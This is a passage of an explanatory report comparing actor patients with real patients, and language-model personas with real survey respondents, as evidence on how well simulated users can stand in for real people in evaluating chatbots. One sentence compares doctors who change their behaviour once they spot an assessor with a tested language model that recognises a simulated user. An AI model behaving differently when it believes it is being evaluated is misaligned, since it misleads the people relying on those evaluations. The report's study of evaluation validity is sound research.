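Some of this variation reflects what the doctors knew. In Norman's 1985 study, doctors who had helped write the criteria had a good idea of which cases to expect and caught nearly twice as many actors as the others. Prior consent can't explain all of the variation, though, because the doctors in Rethans and Boven's study had also agreed to a visit and caught only 4 percent.

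The measured detection rate also depends on how suspicion is recorded. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online consultations in China, puts the rate at 0 because no doctor voiced any suspicion. That figure would miss a doctor who was suspicious but too polite or too busy to say so. In a British study of pharmacies, *It's not what you do it's the way that it's measured*, the researchers gave staff reply-paid postcards for reporting the date, time and details of a suspected visit. Elias and colleagues planned to wait about two months after the second of two visits before asking doctors whether they had suspected anything. The visits were at least four months apart, so by then a doctor might have forgotten a passing doubt about the first patient. The question itself could also make a doctor doubt a patient who had seemed ordinary at the time.

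A detection rate also means little without the number of false alarms. A doctor who suspects half of all new patients will catch about half the actors, even with no ability to tell them from real patients. Norman avoided this problem in an earlier study, from 1982, by having ten doctors in training each see four real patients and four actors in random order and guess which were which. They were right 67 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Tamblyn concluded that no study had found detection better than chance, but that seems to understate how well these doctors did. If all ten guessed about all eight patients, they got about 54 of 80 right, and a score that high would happen by luck about once in several hundred tries.

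### Doctors who know they are being tested

Kahan and colleagues found that the young doctors in their study scored substantially higher, both on a checklist and on an overall rating, when they had spotted the actor. The gap also appeared when the researchers compared a doctor's detected visit with the same doctor's undetected one, which suggests that it didn't arise simply because better doctors are better at spotting actors. The cause could still run partly in the other direction, since a doctor who happened to ask more questions on one day may have been more likely to find out. Kahan and colleagues think the doctors knew how to deal with a drinking problem and made more effort when they realised someone was assessing them.

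In California, the actors' checklists agreed with hidden sound recordings on 91 percent of items, but doctors reported detecting the actor in two thirds of those visits. The records could therefore be right about what a doctor did and still be a poor guide to how that doctor treats other patients. The same concern applies when a tested language model recognises a simulated user. Some researchers discard visits in which the actor was detected. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, pharmacists who suspected an actor were to telephone the researchers, who would drop the visit if the pharmacist was right.

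Open observation seems to have a similar effect. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a review of research in poorer countries, includes a study in which measures of care were typically 16.4 percentage points higher when researchers watched openly than when they sent covert actors. Depending on the measure, results under open observation ranged from 1.7 points lower to 61.1 points higher. Another study in the review compared children's medical records from observed and unobserved consultations and found almost no difference.

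### What gave the actors away

Kahan and colleagues asked the doctors how they had recognised the actors. The doctors most often cited the actors' behaviour and background, for example that an actor "did not act like a drinker" or came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients. The researchers advised future studies to match actors to the clinic's population and make sure the role fits what doctors expect.

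Choosing actors who resemble the patient population should make their portrayals more authentic. *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, a study in Pakistan, recruited 32 ordinary members of the public for training to make the visits realistic, then chose 23 of them to play the patients. But fitting the doctor's expectations is a different aim, and it can conflict with authenticity. Many people with a drinking problem don't fit the stereotype. A doctor might never suspect an actor who slurred his words and smelled of gin, but might suspect a real patient who was sober, well dressed and worried about his blood pressure. A covert visit shows whether the portrayal fits the doctor's idea of such a patient, and the accuracy of that idea depends on the doctor's experience.

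### Real patients as the standard

The reviewers in SCIP and the trainers in the cancer-pain study checked actors' performances against a script. If the script had been wrong about how people behave, they would not have marked an actor down for following it. Researchers can find such mistakes only by comparing the portrayal with real patients. Tamblyn regarded the real patient as the gold standard, but in 1989 she knew of no study that had measured an actor's errors directly against one. She did find three studies that compared how well doctors or students performed with actors and with real patients.

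In Norman's 1982 study, ten doctors saw the same four cases twice, once with a real patient and once with an actor. They collected about the same amount of information from both, and their scores for diagnosis and for planning tests did not differ significantly. In one case the scores were as much as 15 percent apart, but ten doctors were too few to show whether a gap of that size was real. The number of critical findings they uncovered did differ, mainly because one real patient had forgotten, or at least did not mention, facts in the medical record. The researchers had written the scoring criteria from that record, so doctors lost marks for facts the patient had not told them.

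An actor who recites a patient's whole medical record gives a more accurate history than the real patient would, which makes the portrayal less authentic. Norman recommended basing scripts on what the patient remembers instead. This makes the case harder for the student but closer to the task doctors face.

In the second study, Nowotony and Grove had 54 medical students take histories in six cases and randomly assigned each student a real patient or an actor for each case. Scores with real patients and actors were similar in five cases. The researchers attributed the difference in the sixth to an actor who kept making the same errors, which a check against the script could have caught. In the third study, Sanson and Poole found no significant difference in how much empathy students showed to real patients and to actors.

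These results are encouraging for the presenting role, because they suggest that students can show much the same skills with a good actor as with a patient. They are weaker evidence that actors and patients behave alike, because all three studies scored the doctor or student. A patient can ramble, contradict herself or hold back something embarrassing without changing that score.

SCIP's script had more connection to real life than most. It included lines from real family meetings, the actors had been through something similar, and the doctors who took part rated how realistic the scene was. But the researchers made the daughter passive because they expected the writing exercise to make the most difference with a family like hers, not because most daughters are passive. That was a sensible choice for their trial, but even a perfect performance of the part would not show how relatives in general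 respond to bad news.

A developer could borrow most of these methods for the persona of the churchgoing mother. Two reviewers could read all her conversations with the chatbot, mark each place where she forgets that she has three children, and separate the slips that might have changed the chatbot's reply from those that wouldn't have. But even an error rate close to zero wouldn't show whether real mothers like her would ask the question that way.

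## Real patients and actors rating the same doctors

Actors who visit doctors undercover often fill in a questionnaire afterwards about how the doctor treated them. Their answers are unscripted, so researchers can check them only by asking real patients about the same doctors. Fiscella, Franks and colleagues (2007) did this for 100 primary care doctors around Rochester, New York, in *Ratings of Physician Communication by Real and Standardized Patients*. They found that the actors and the patients ranked the doctors quite differently. Their study is the closest medical parallel to having a persona rate a chatbot in place of a real stakeholder.

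### Two actors and 49 patients for each doctor

Each doctor agreed to two unannounced visits from actors within a year. One actor complained of ordinary heartburn, with chest pain at night that got worse with food and better with antacids. The other played a patient with vague chest pain, several unexplained symptoms, and more distress. The actors hid recorders in purses and backpacks, according to *Rochester Participatory Decision-Making Scale (RPAD)* (Shields, Franks and colleagues, 2005), which analysed the same visits. Each actor also asked whether the symptoms could mean something serious.

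After the visit, the actor completed five items from the Health Care Climate Questionnaire, which measures how well a doctor supports a patient's autonomy in health decisions. They cover, for example, whether the doctor offered options, encouraged questions and tried to understand the patient's view before suggesting a change. The actor scored each item from 1 to 5, so the total ranges from 5 to 25.

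A research assistant gave the same five items to about 50 consecutive patients in each doctor's waiting room. Of the patients approached, 96 percent took part, which is very high for a patient survey. The researchers ended up with ratings from both patients and actors for 96 doctors.

| | Real patients | Actors |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per doctor | about 49 | 2 |
| Mean score, out of 25 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
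| Standard deviation (spread of single ratings) | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Reliability of one rating | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of a doctor's average | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The patients' mean was 4.8 points higher. Rezaei and Mehrabani (2014), in *A comparison of the scorings of real and standardized patients*, found a gap in the same direction among 80 doctors in Shiraz, Iran, though its size is unclear from their short report. A constant gap doesn't affect how doctors rank, but it matters a lot when there is a pass mark. If an insurer required 20 points, the average Rochester doctor would pass on the patients' ratings and fail on the actors'.

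The weak agreement between the two groups' rankings is a more serious problem. The rank correlation, which compares only the order in which each group put the doctors, was 0.28. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, actors and patients would agree on which of two randomly chosen doctors is better about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A developer who asks a persona to choose between two drafts of a chatbot's reply needs it to agree with real people considerably more often than that.

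### Why one actor's rating was more reliable than one patient's

Ratings vary partly because doctors differ and partly for other reasons, such as the rater's taste, mood or complaint. The reliability of a single rating is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between doctors. This share was 40 percent for actors and 7 percent for patients, which means that two patients of the same doctor hardly agreed more than patients of different doctors.

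Averaging several ratings reduces the variation that has nothing to do with the doctor. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, the doctors' share is *r* and the rest is 1 − *r*. With *n* independent ratings per doctor, the doctors' share stays the same and the rest shrinks to (1 − *r*)/*n*. The reliability of the average is therefore *r* divided by *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*, which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

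Reliability of the average = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For the patients, this gives 49 × 0.07 / (1 + 48 × 0.07) = 3.43 / 4.36 = 0.79. Fiscella and colleagues report 0.78, and rounding in the 0.07 can explain the difference. For the actors, it gives 2 × 0.40 / (1 + 0.40) = 0.80 / 1.40 = 0.57.

By the same formula, one actor's rating was about as reliable as the average of nine patients' ratings. To reach a reliability of 0.9, a doctor would need ratings from about 120 patients but only 14 actors. This large practical advantage makes actors look like the better raters.

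The actors' advantage came from separating the doctors more widely, not from steadier scoring. A rough calculation from the spreads and reliabilities suggests that doctors differed from one another with a standard deviation of about 3.1 points in the actors' ratings, compared with about 0.8 in the patients'. Everything else contributed about 3.8 points in the actors' ratings and about 3.0 in the patients', so the actors' scores were, if anything, slightly noisier.

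Fiscella and colleagues suggest that actors become discerning judges of doctors. Each actor made at least 25 visits with the same complaint, so she could compare doctors. Most patients have much less to compare with. Patients also gave scores near the top of the scale, which left little room to distinguish between doctors.

### How much of the disagreement was noise

Random error in either set of ratings weakens the correlation between them, so actors and patients could appear to disagree more than they really do. If the two averages have reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.57, two groups with identical underlying views would produce a correlation of only about √(0.78 × 0.57) = 0.67.

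The ordinary correlation between the two sets of doctors' scores was 0.30. Dividing this by 0.67 gives about 0.45, the correlation expected if each doctor had unlimited ratings from both groups. Fiscella and colleagues report 0.47, slightly more than their rounded figures give. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variation shared, so by their estimate actors' and patients' views share at most 22 percent of their variation.

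The correction implies that even an unlimited number of actors, with the same 49 patients per doctor, would raise the observed correlation only from 0.30 to about 0.4. With 96 doctors, the true value behind the 0.30 could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. But even 0.5 would become only about 0.7 after correction, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

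The Spearman-Brown formula treats anything that raters have in common as information about the doctor, including a shared bias. Suppose Dr. Lee always describes three treatments and asks which one the patient prefers, while Dr. Novak recommends one and explains why. If every actor has been trained to value a choice of options, they will all rate Lee above Novak, and their ratings will be very reliable. But Novak's patients may be frightened, feel that he understands them, and hate the idea of choosing between three treatments. The actors' ratings would then be a poor substitute for the patients' opinion, because they measure the doctors against the standard the actors learned in training.

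More ratings from the same source can't reveal this, because each new actor shares the same bias. Language models make the mistake easy to repeat on a larger scale, because they can produce many ratings with little variation. If two runs of a persona correlate at 0.90, the formula gives the average of ten runs a reliability of 0.99, whether or not the real mothers agreed with the persona.

### Missing the doctors whom patients liked least

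Tamblyn and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Canada. *Can standardized patients predict real-patient satisfaction with the doctor-patient relationship?* (1994) compared actors' and real patients' ratings of 26 residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The correlation was 0.42, or 0.51 after adjustment. The two studies' results are compatible, although Fiscella and colleagues call their own correlations somewhat lower. Rochester's corrected figure of 0.47 is close to 0.51, and with only 26 residents, the true value behind the 0.42 could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.69.

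The actors failed to identify the residents whom patients rated lowest. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to find doctors who need help, but it is unsurprising with a correlation of 0.42. Among 100 doctors whose scores follow a bell curve, the actors' bottom 20 would include only about eight of the patients' bottom 20, compared with four by guessing. Developers often run evaluations to find the replies that people would object to most, and a persona with the same level of agreement would miss more than half of them.

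### Timing, familiarity and the choice of actors

The Rochester comparison was slightly unfair to the actors. They rated a single visit just after it ended, while the patients rated their doctor in general as they waited for that day's visit. Fiscella and colleagues could partly test whether these differences mattered, because halfway through the study they obtained a second questionnaire for use after visits. It asked how patient-centred the doctor had been, and 1,730 patients of 57 doctors completed it.

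The results hardly changed. Patients still gave higher scores than actors, averaging 51.5 out of 56 against 38.2, and the correlation between the two groups was 0.26. A single patient's rating was again much less reliable than a single actor's, at 0.06 against 0.40. The correlation is imprecise because it is based on 57 doctors, but nothing suggests that asking patients after the visit would have brought their ratings close to the actors'.

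Long relationships probably explain more. Over half of the patients had been with their doctor for more than five years, and fewer than 8 percent for less than a year. Patients who dislike a doctor tend to leave, and those who stay may get used to the doctor's manner. Both effects would raise the scores and shrink the differences between doctors. For example, a blunt doctor can end up with patients who like bluntness, although a stranger would rate the same doctor poorly.

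Fiscella and colleagues adjusted the patients' scores for the length of the relationship, but no adjustment can recover the opinions of patients who have already left. A better test would compare the actors only with patients in their first year with a doctor. But the study had fewer than four such patients per doctor, and an average of four ratings would have a reliability of only about 0.23. The same selection happens with a chatbot, because people who dislike it can stop using it and won't appear in a survey of its regular users.

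Shields and colleagues provide evidence on what the actors were responding to. Coders listened to recordings of the actors' visits and scored how much the doctor encouraged the patient to take part in decisions. These scores correlated at 0.36 with the actors' ratings on the climate questionnaire but at only 0.07 with the patients'. Part of this gap is an artefact of using individual patients' ratings. Doctors account for only 7 percent of the variation in those ratings, so the highest possible correlation is √0.07, or about 0.26. If the ratings were averaged over 49 patients, the same relationship would appear as a correlation of roughly 0.23.

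The remaining gap also has an innocent explanation. The actors rated the same conversation that the coders heard, and the patients had not been in it. Shields and colleagues also report that when a fax told the doctors two days after the visit that an actor had come, 40 percent could identify the actor. Some of those doctors may have behaved differently from usual, as doctors did in Kahan's study, although Fiscella and colleagues cite research in which detection made little difference.

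All five Rochester actors were white and middle-aged, and Fiscella and colleagues warn that actors from ethnic minorities might have given different ratings. But the patients were demographically similar to the actors, at 84 percent white with an average age of 45, so a broad demographic match was evidently not enough to make the actors rate as the patients did. The more obvious differences were that the actors had no pain to worry about, had met dozens of doctors in quick succession, and would never need this doctor again. A persona prompt that gives the mother's age, home and church matches her only demographically, as the actors matched the patients.

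### Two judgments of the same consultation

In *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016) had patients and trained raters judge the same consultations, which removed the differences in visit and timing. They filmed patients seeing family doctors in England and asked each patient to rate the doctor's communication immediately afterwards. Four doctors who taught communication skills then rated 56 of the films. These raters were not actors, so the study can't explain why the Rochester actors disagreed with patients, but it does show whether trained raters and patients agree about the same conversation.

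Patients' and trained raters' scores agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.29, or 0.33 after correction for noise in the trained raters' scores. Burt and colleagues had chosen the 28 consultations with the lowest patient scores and drawn the other 28 at random from those that patients rated good or very good throughout. Such a wide range of scores usually raises a correlation, so agreement in ordinary consultations may be even weaker.

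Patients and trained raters disagreed mostly about bad consultations. Patients gave at least 75 out of 100 to 15 of the 18 consultations that the raters scored highest, but also to 8 of the 19 that the raters scored lowest. A low patient score was therefore a fairly good sign of poor communication by professional standards, but a high score was only weak evidence of good communication.

Burt and colleagues suggest that averaging many patients' scores for each doctor would bring them close to trained raters' scores. In their simulation, the correlation reached 0.97 with 30 patients per doctor. But they assumed that patients' scores rise on average with the trained raters' score and that a doctor communicates equally well in every consultation, so averaging enough patients was bound to produce a high correlation. The Rochester study had 49 real patients per doctor, and their average scores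 still correlated at only 0.30 with the actors' scores.

Actors may judge more like professionals than like patients. In *Can we rely on simulated patients' satisfaction with their consultation*, actors played a woman who had seen blood when using the toilet and feared cancer. The actors judged whether they were satisfied, and professional observers judged whether the young doctor's communication was acceptable. The two verdicts agreed in 74 percent of 62 consultations. Because the verdicts were yes-or-no, this figure can't be compared directly with the correlations from Rochester or England, but it is what we would expect if training gives actors something like a professional's standard.

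### Whose opinion counts

Fiscella and colleagues point out that there is no external standard for judging whether patients or actors rate doctors more accurately. They still favour the actors' ratings because these are statistically more reliable and spread more widely over the scale. Because the correlation is low, the choice of raters would change which doctors were rewarded, so they advise caution about using patient ratings alone to decide doctors' pay or renew their credentials. Someone who wants to know how patients feel could see the same low correlation as a reason to be cautious about actors' ratings.

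The choice depends on the question. If a health system wants to know whether doctors follow good practice in explaining treatments, a trained judge may well do better than a patient who has never seen it done properly. If it wants to know what patients think of their doctors, it needs the patients' own views, however much they vary. AHRQ's *Principles Underlying CAHPS Surveys*, which sets rules for a family of American patient surveys, limits questions to matters on which the patient is the best or only source, such as whether the doctor explained things in a way the patient could understand. An actor who has rehearsed the illness for hours can easily follow an explanation that would confuse someone hearing the diagnosis for the first time.

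Patients' answers on a form can still differ from what they think. Burt and colleagues cite interview studies in which patients made excuses for poor care or avoided giving low scores, partly because they depended on the people treating them. They think this explains the high ratings of bad consultations more plausibly than a real difference in taste, although their data can't separate the two. They also say that trained raters are not more competent judges than patients.

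If patients are holding back, researchers can question them anonymously, interview them at length, or ask again after they have changed doctors. These methods all try to get closer to the patient's own opinion, whereas an actor's rating introduces someone else's. Similarly, the churchgoing mother may politely rate the chatbot's reply 4 when she privately thinks it deserves a 2. A persona that rates it 2 on every run would happen to match her private opinion, but the developer could learn that only by getting a franker answer from her.

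## Language models predicting the answers of particular survey respondents

None of the Rochester actors stood in for a particular patient, so Fiscella and colleagues could compare the actors with real patients only through the doctors both groups had rated. Researchers can test language models more strictly. They describe a real person to the model, have it fill in a questionnaire as that person, and compare its answers with the ones the person gave. In the best-known study of this kind, personas built from two-hour interviews predicted people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But a reanalysis of four other datasets found that models' predictions explained at most 11 percent of the variation in how individuals' answers deviated from those people generally give. Both results can be true, because a model can get a high accuracy score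 mainly by predicting the answers people generally give.

### Silicon samples

Much of the optimism about personas goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They argue that a language model has many biases rather than one, because its training text comes from many different groups. Giving the model a description of a person should therefore lead it to express the opinions of similar people. They call the degree to which this works "algorithmic fidelity" and a set of artificial respondents a "silicon sample".

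Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each respondent in a survey of American voters, with details such as race, age, party, ideology and churchgoing. They had GPT-3, a model from 2020, complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for...", and did the same for 2012 and 2020. Mitt Romney got 39.1 percent of the model's votes in 2012 and 40.4 percent of the real respondents' votes. The gaps were larger for Donald Trump, who got 43.2 percent from the model and 47.7 percent from the respondents in 2016, and 47.2 percent from the model and 41.2 percent from the respondents in 2020.

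In 85 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the year, GPT-3 also named the candidate the respondent reported voting for. It was correct for 97 percent of strong partisans, but the backstory stated their party, so assuming that they voted for their own party's candidate would probably have done about as well. For independents who leaned towards neither party, it was correct only 53 to 62 percent of the time.

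In another test, people read lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans and guessed whether a person or a computer had written them. They attributed 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists to a person. GPT-3 also reproduced correlations between survey answers, such as the one between party and ideology.

Argyle and colleagues claim algorithmic fidelity only for groups. They say it "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual", and in their test of survey answers they did not check how well the model predicted individuals' answers. They suggest using silicon samples to try out questions and hypotheses before paying human respondents. The word-list study cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

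### Two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life story and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as politics, religion and family, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. A language model read each participant's interview transcript and answered the same questions.

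The original version of the paper reported that these personas were 85 percent as accurate as the participants' own second answers. This figure is the personas' accuracy divided by the participants' own, not the share of answers the personas got right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts the same ratio at about 70 percent for personas with only demographic information. Other papers still quote the 85 percent, including *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how adults judge Canada's AI strategy. But Park and colleagues have since rerun their simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and the latest version of their paper reports the share of correct answers. The last column below divides each share by the participants' own.

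| How the answers were predicted | Correct answers | Relative to people's own retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Persona from a short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Persona from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Persona from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Persona from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
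| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Guessing the most common answer for everyone is 75 percent as accurate as the retest, without using any information about individuals. The interview persona's 87 percent is a substantial improvement on that baseline, though less impressive than the figure alone suggests. It closes half the gap between the baseline and the retest, or two thirds when survey answers are added to the persona. A demographic persona closes only about 5 percent of the gap.

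Park and colleagues also compared each persona's answers with those of a model given no information about anyone. The demographic personas agreed with this generic model on 75 percent of answers and with the people they represented on 61 percent. The personas built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic model on 64 percent and with the people they represented on 73 percent. The prompt for the churchgoing mother resembles the prompts for the demographic personas.

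The interviews helped partly because participants had already stated their answers to about one in ten survey questions and given clues to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. A shorter interview may be enough, since randomly deleting 80 percent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

The extra information did not help with the money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the most detailed personas were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and when people made the choices a second time, their answers differed from their first by 0.21. Knowing what people say about themselves evidently doesn't help predict how they will behave when money is involved.

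Three of the authors founded Simile, which sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards. The revised version does include the comparison with the most common answer, which makes the results look less impressive.

### One set of personas, two conclusions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In the last of four sessions, participants answered some earlier questions again, and their two sets of answers matched with 82 percent accuracy. The researchers then gave a language model each person's other answers and had it predict the repeated ones. Its accuracy was about 72 percent, or 88 percent of the accuracy participants achieved in matching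 their own earlier answers, which seems to confirm Park's result.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for the 19 new studies reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies, known together as the Megastudy, had 164 outcomes and covered topics such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. To measure a persona's accuracy, they divided the distance between its answer and the person's answer by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the persona answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83 percent.

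| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers from the person | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Giving the model more than 500 of a person's answers raised its accuracy by just 1.4 percentage points over giving it no information about them, and random answers scored 63 percent. Peng and colleagues therefore also checked whether the people who gave higher answers to each question had personas that gave higher answers too. The full personas did better than the others on this measure, but the average correlation was only about 0.2.

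The first version of Park's paper reported much higher correlations, but these were correlations across questions for each person. The flat panel of religious parents in the first section showed that such a correlation can be fairly high without any information about how people differ.

The personas' averages also typically differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that a sample of ten real people would estimate the human average about as well.

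### Splitting an answer into its parts

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why these two studies of the same personas reached opposite conclusions. They split each answer in three steps:

1. They subtract the item mean, which leaves the personal deviation.
2. They separate the deviation into a stable part, which persists when people answer again, and noise, which doesn't.
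3. They split the stable part into the person's general tendency to give high or low answers and their view of the particular question.

Ruth, one of the three invented parents from the first section, answered 1, 5 and 2 to statements about the chatbot's reply. The item means were 3, 4 and 2, so her deviations were −2, +1 and 0. If she answers 2, 4 and 1 a month later and the item means stay the same, her new deviations are −1, 0 and −1. Averaging the two occasions gives −1.5, +0.5 and −0.5 as a rough estimate of the stable part. These average −0.5, so Ruth generally answers half a point lower than other parents. Subtracting that general tendency leaves −1, +1 and 0 as the estimate of her view of each statement.

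| Statement | Item mean | General tendency | View of this statement | Noise | Ruth's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It respects my faith" | 3 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| "It leaves the decision to me" | 4 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | 5 |
| "I would recommend it to other parents" | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 2 |

Two answers per statement are too few to do this reliably for one person. Ahn and colleagues instead estimated how much each part contributes overall, using 49 questions that about 2,000 participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered twice, typically four weeks apart. They found that 38.8 percent of the variation in personal deviations was noise and 61.2 percent was stable, which put the retest ceiling at 61.2 percent. General tendencies made up only 6.4 points of that ceiling, and views of particular questions made up the other 54.8. A persona of Ruth therefore mostly has to capture what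 she thinks about the question at hand, since knowing that she is a harsh rater helps little.

Ruth's answers also show how a persona can seem as accurate as a retest. Each of her second answers differs from her first by one point on a scale with a range of four points, so her retest accuracy is 75 percent. The item means (3, 4 and 2) differ from her first answers by 2, 1 and 0 points, which is also one point on average. A persona that gave the item means as its answers for every parent would be "100 percent as accurate" as Ruth herself, although it would contain no information about her. This can happen because Ruth's second answers reflect her real views but also contain new noise, which the item means don't.

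The real data showed a similar result. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed Toubia's test, the language model reached 89.0 percent of the retest accuracy, but predicting each item's mean answer for every respondent reached 92.6 percent.

### Predicting the average for everyone

Ahn and colleagues made the same comparison in four datasets: Twin-2K-500, the Megastudy, SocSci210 (a collection of 210 social science experiments), and GPT-3's answers to four questions from Argyle's study. For each participant, they calculated the item mean from other people's answers, so that the participant's own answer could not affect the prediction.

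| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Personal deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Argyle's voter survey, GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a model trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The item mean predicted answers more accurately than the model in all four datasets. The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The last column is the squared correlation between predicted and real deviations, where 100 percent would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. In Twin-2K-500, the model's 5.3 percent is about 9 percent of the retest ceiling, so most of the variation it missed was stable rather than noise.

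This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the item mean comes from people who answered the same question, and most of the models had no such answers. A developer with a new chatbot reply and no human ratings can't use an item mean. The models were also fairly good at predicting which questions get high answers. Across 133 Megastudy questions, their average answers correlated with the human averages at 0.77.

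A model can also lose to the item mean while knowing something about individuals. Suppose its predicted deviations correlate with the real ones at *r* and spread *k* times as widely. If the real deviations have a variance of 1, the item mean's average squared error is 1. If the model gets the averages right, its own error is:

1 + *k*² − 2*rk*

This is below 1 only if *k* is less than 2*r*. In the Megastudy, *r* was about 0.21, so the model's spread would have had to be less than 0.42 times the human spread, but it was typically 0.63 times. With such a weak correlation, a persona panel loses accuracy if its answers vary as much as real people's do.

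To check that the predictions contained information about individuals, Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned them among participants in the same study 10,000 times. As in the shuffled panel of parents, this breaks only the link between the predictions and the person. The predictions explained 4.4 percent of the deviations when matched to the right people and never more than 0.04 percent when reassigned, so they did contain information about individuals, but very little.

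### Richer personas, newer models and more training

Richer personas helped only a little in the Megastudy. GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 percent of the deviations with no information about the person, 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full record. Two newer models did no better with the same records. GPT-5 explained 2.2 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8 percent, though neither is among the best models now.

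The records contained more predictive information than the language models used. Ahn and colleagues used the same records to predict deviations with ridge regression, a standard statistical method. It explained 9.0 percent in the Megastudy and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. But the regression also learned from other participants' answers to the same question, so a language model without those answers might not have been able to do as well. In Twin-2K-500, participants' own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of the stable variation in people's views of particular questions, while the language model recovered 10 percent.

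Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on people's answers, made personas look more realistic but no better at predicting individuals. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, and the spread of its predictions in the Megastudy rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the share of variation it explained through people's views of particular questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent in the Megastudy and from 5.7 to 0.5 percent in Twin-2K-500. A developer who checked only the spread of answers would have thought that fine-tuning had improved the model.

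Park and colleagues had more success because they trained on the questions the model would be tested on. They fine-tuned an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to those questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. The experiments in SocSci210 suggest that such gains don't carry over to new questions. One fine-tuned model explained 7.6 percent of deviations in the studies used for its training but only 0.7 percent in new studies, where a model without this training explained 1.8 percent. A developer could therefore train a persona panel on questions that many parents have already answered, but shouldn't expect it to predict how those parents would judge a new kind of reply.

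### Opinions about policy

The models did much better on the policy questions in Twin-2K-500, which are also the closest to what a value evaluation measures. Participants rated their own support for ten policies and estimated how much of the public supported each one. The other 29 questions came mostly from experiments on judgement and decision-making. The table shows how much of the variation in personal deviations came from stable views of particular questions, and how much of that variation the model and people's own earlier answers could predict.

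| Questions | Stable views of particular questions | Predicted by the model | Predicted by the person's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7% | 13.4% | 38.8% |
| Estimated public support for them | 33.9% | 1.5% | 15.8% |
| 29 other questions | 49.7% | 0.4% | 25.6% |

The model captured about a quarter of people's stable views on particular policies and nearly half of their general tendency to support or oppose policies, but less than a hundredth of their stable views on the 29 other questions. The overall figure of 5.3 percent therefore understates how well personas can predict political opinions and overstates how well they predict most other answers in this dataset.

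Argyle's data show a similar pattern, with GPT-3's predictions explaining 21 percent of the deviations in ideology and 19 percent in party, but 5 percent in political interest and almost none in patriotism. Predictions were probably better on some questions because the backstories contained closely related facts. A person's ideology is a strong clue to their party, and the Twin-2K-500 personas included party, ideology, religion and how often the person attended services. Ahn and colleagues point out that their comparison can't show whether the personas lacked relevant information on the other questions or the model failed to use it.

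This may also explain much of the gap between Park's results and the Megastudy's. Park's survey questions were largely about attitudes, and the richest personas included the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. The Megastudy asked people to react to new situations, using records that were mostly about personality, reasoning and economic choices. The newer language model may also have helped Park, but probably not much, since the interview personas now reach 87 percent of the retest by the calculation in the table above, up from 85 percent originally.

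A persona with the churchgoing mother's answers to related questions could plausibly predict much better than chance whether she thinks schools should teach children about sex, because this is a policy question and her churchgoing is relevant to it. The persona may be worse at predicting whether she finds a particular reply respectful, which may depend on a phrase or on what happened at her son's school last year. Even on policies, the model missed three quarters of people's stable views of particular questions. The evidence also comes from only ten policies in a single task, with different answer scales for different sets of questions.

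### Thirty-seven models and one questionnaire

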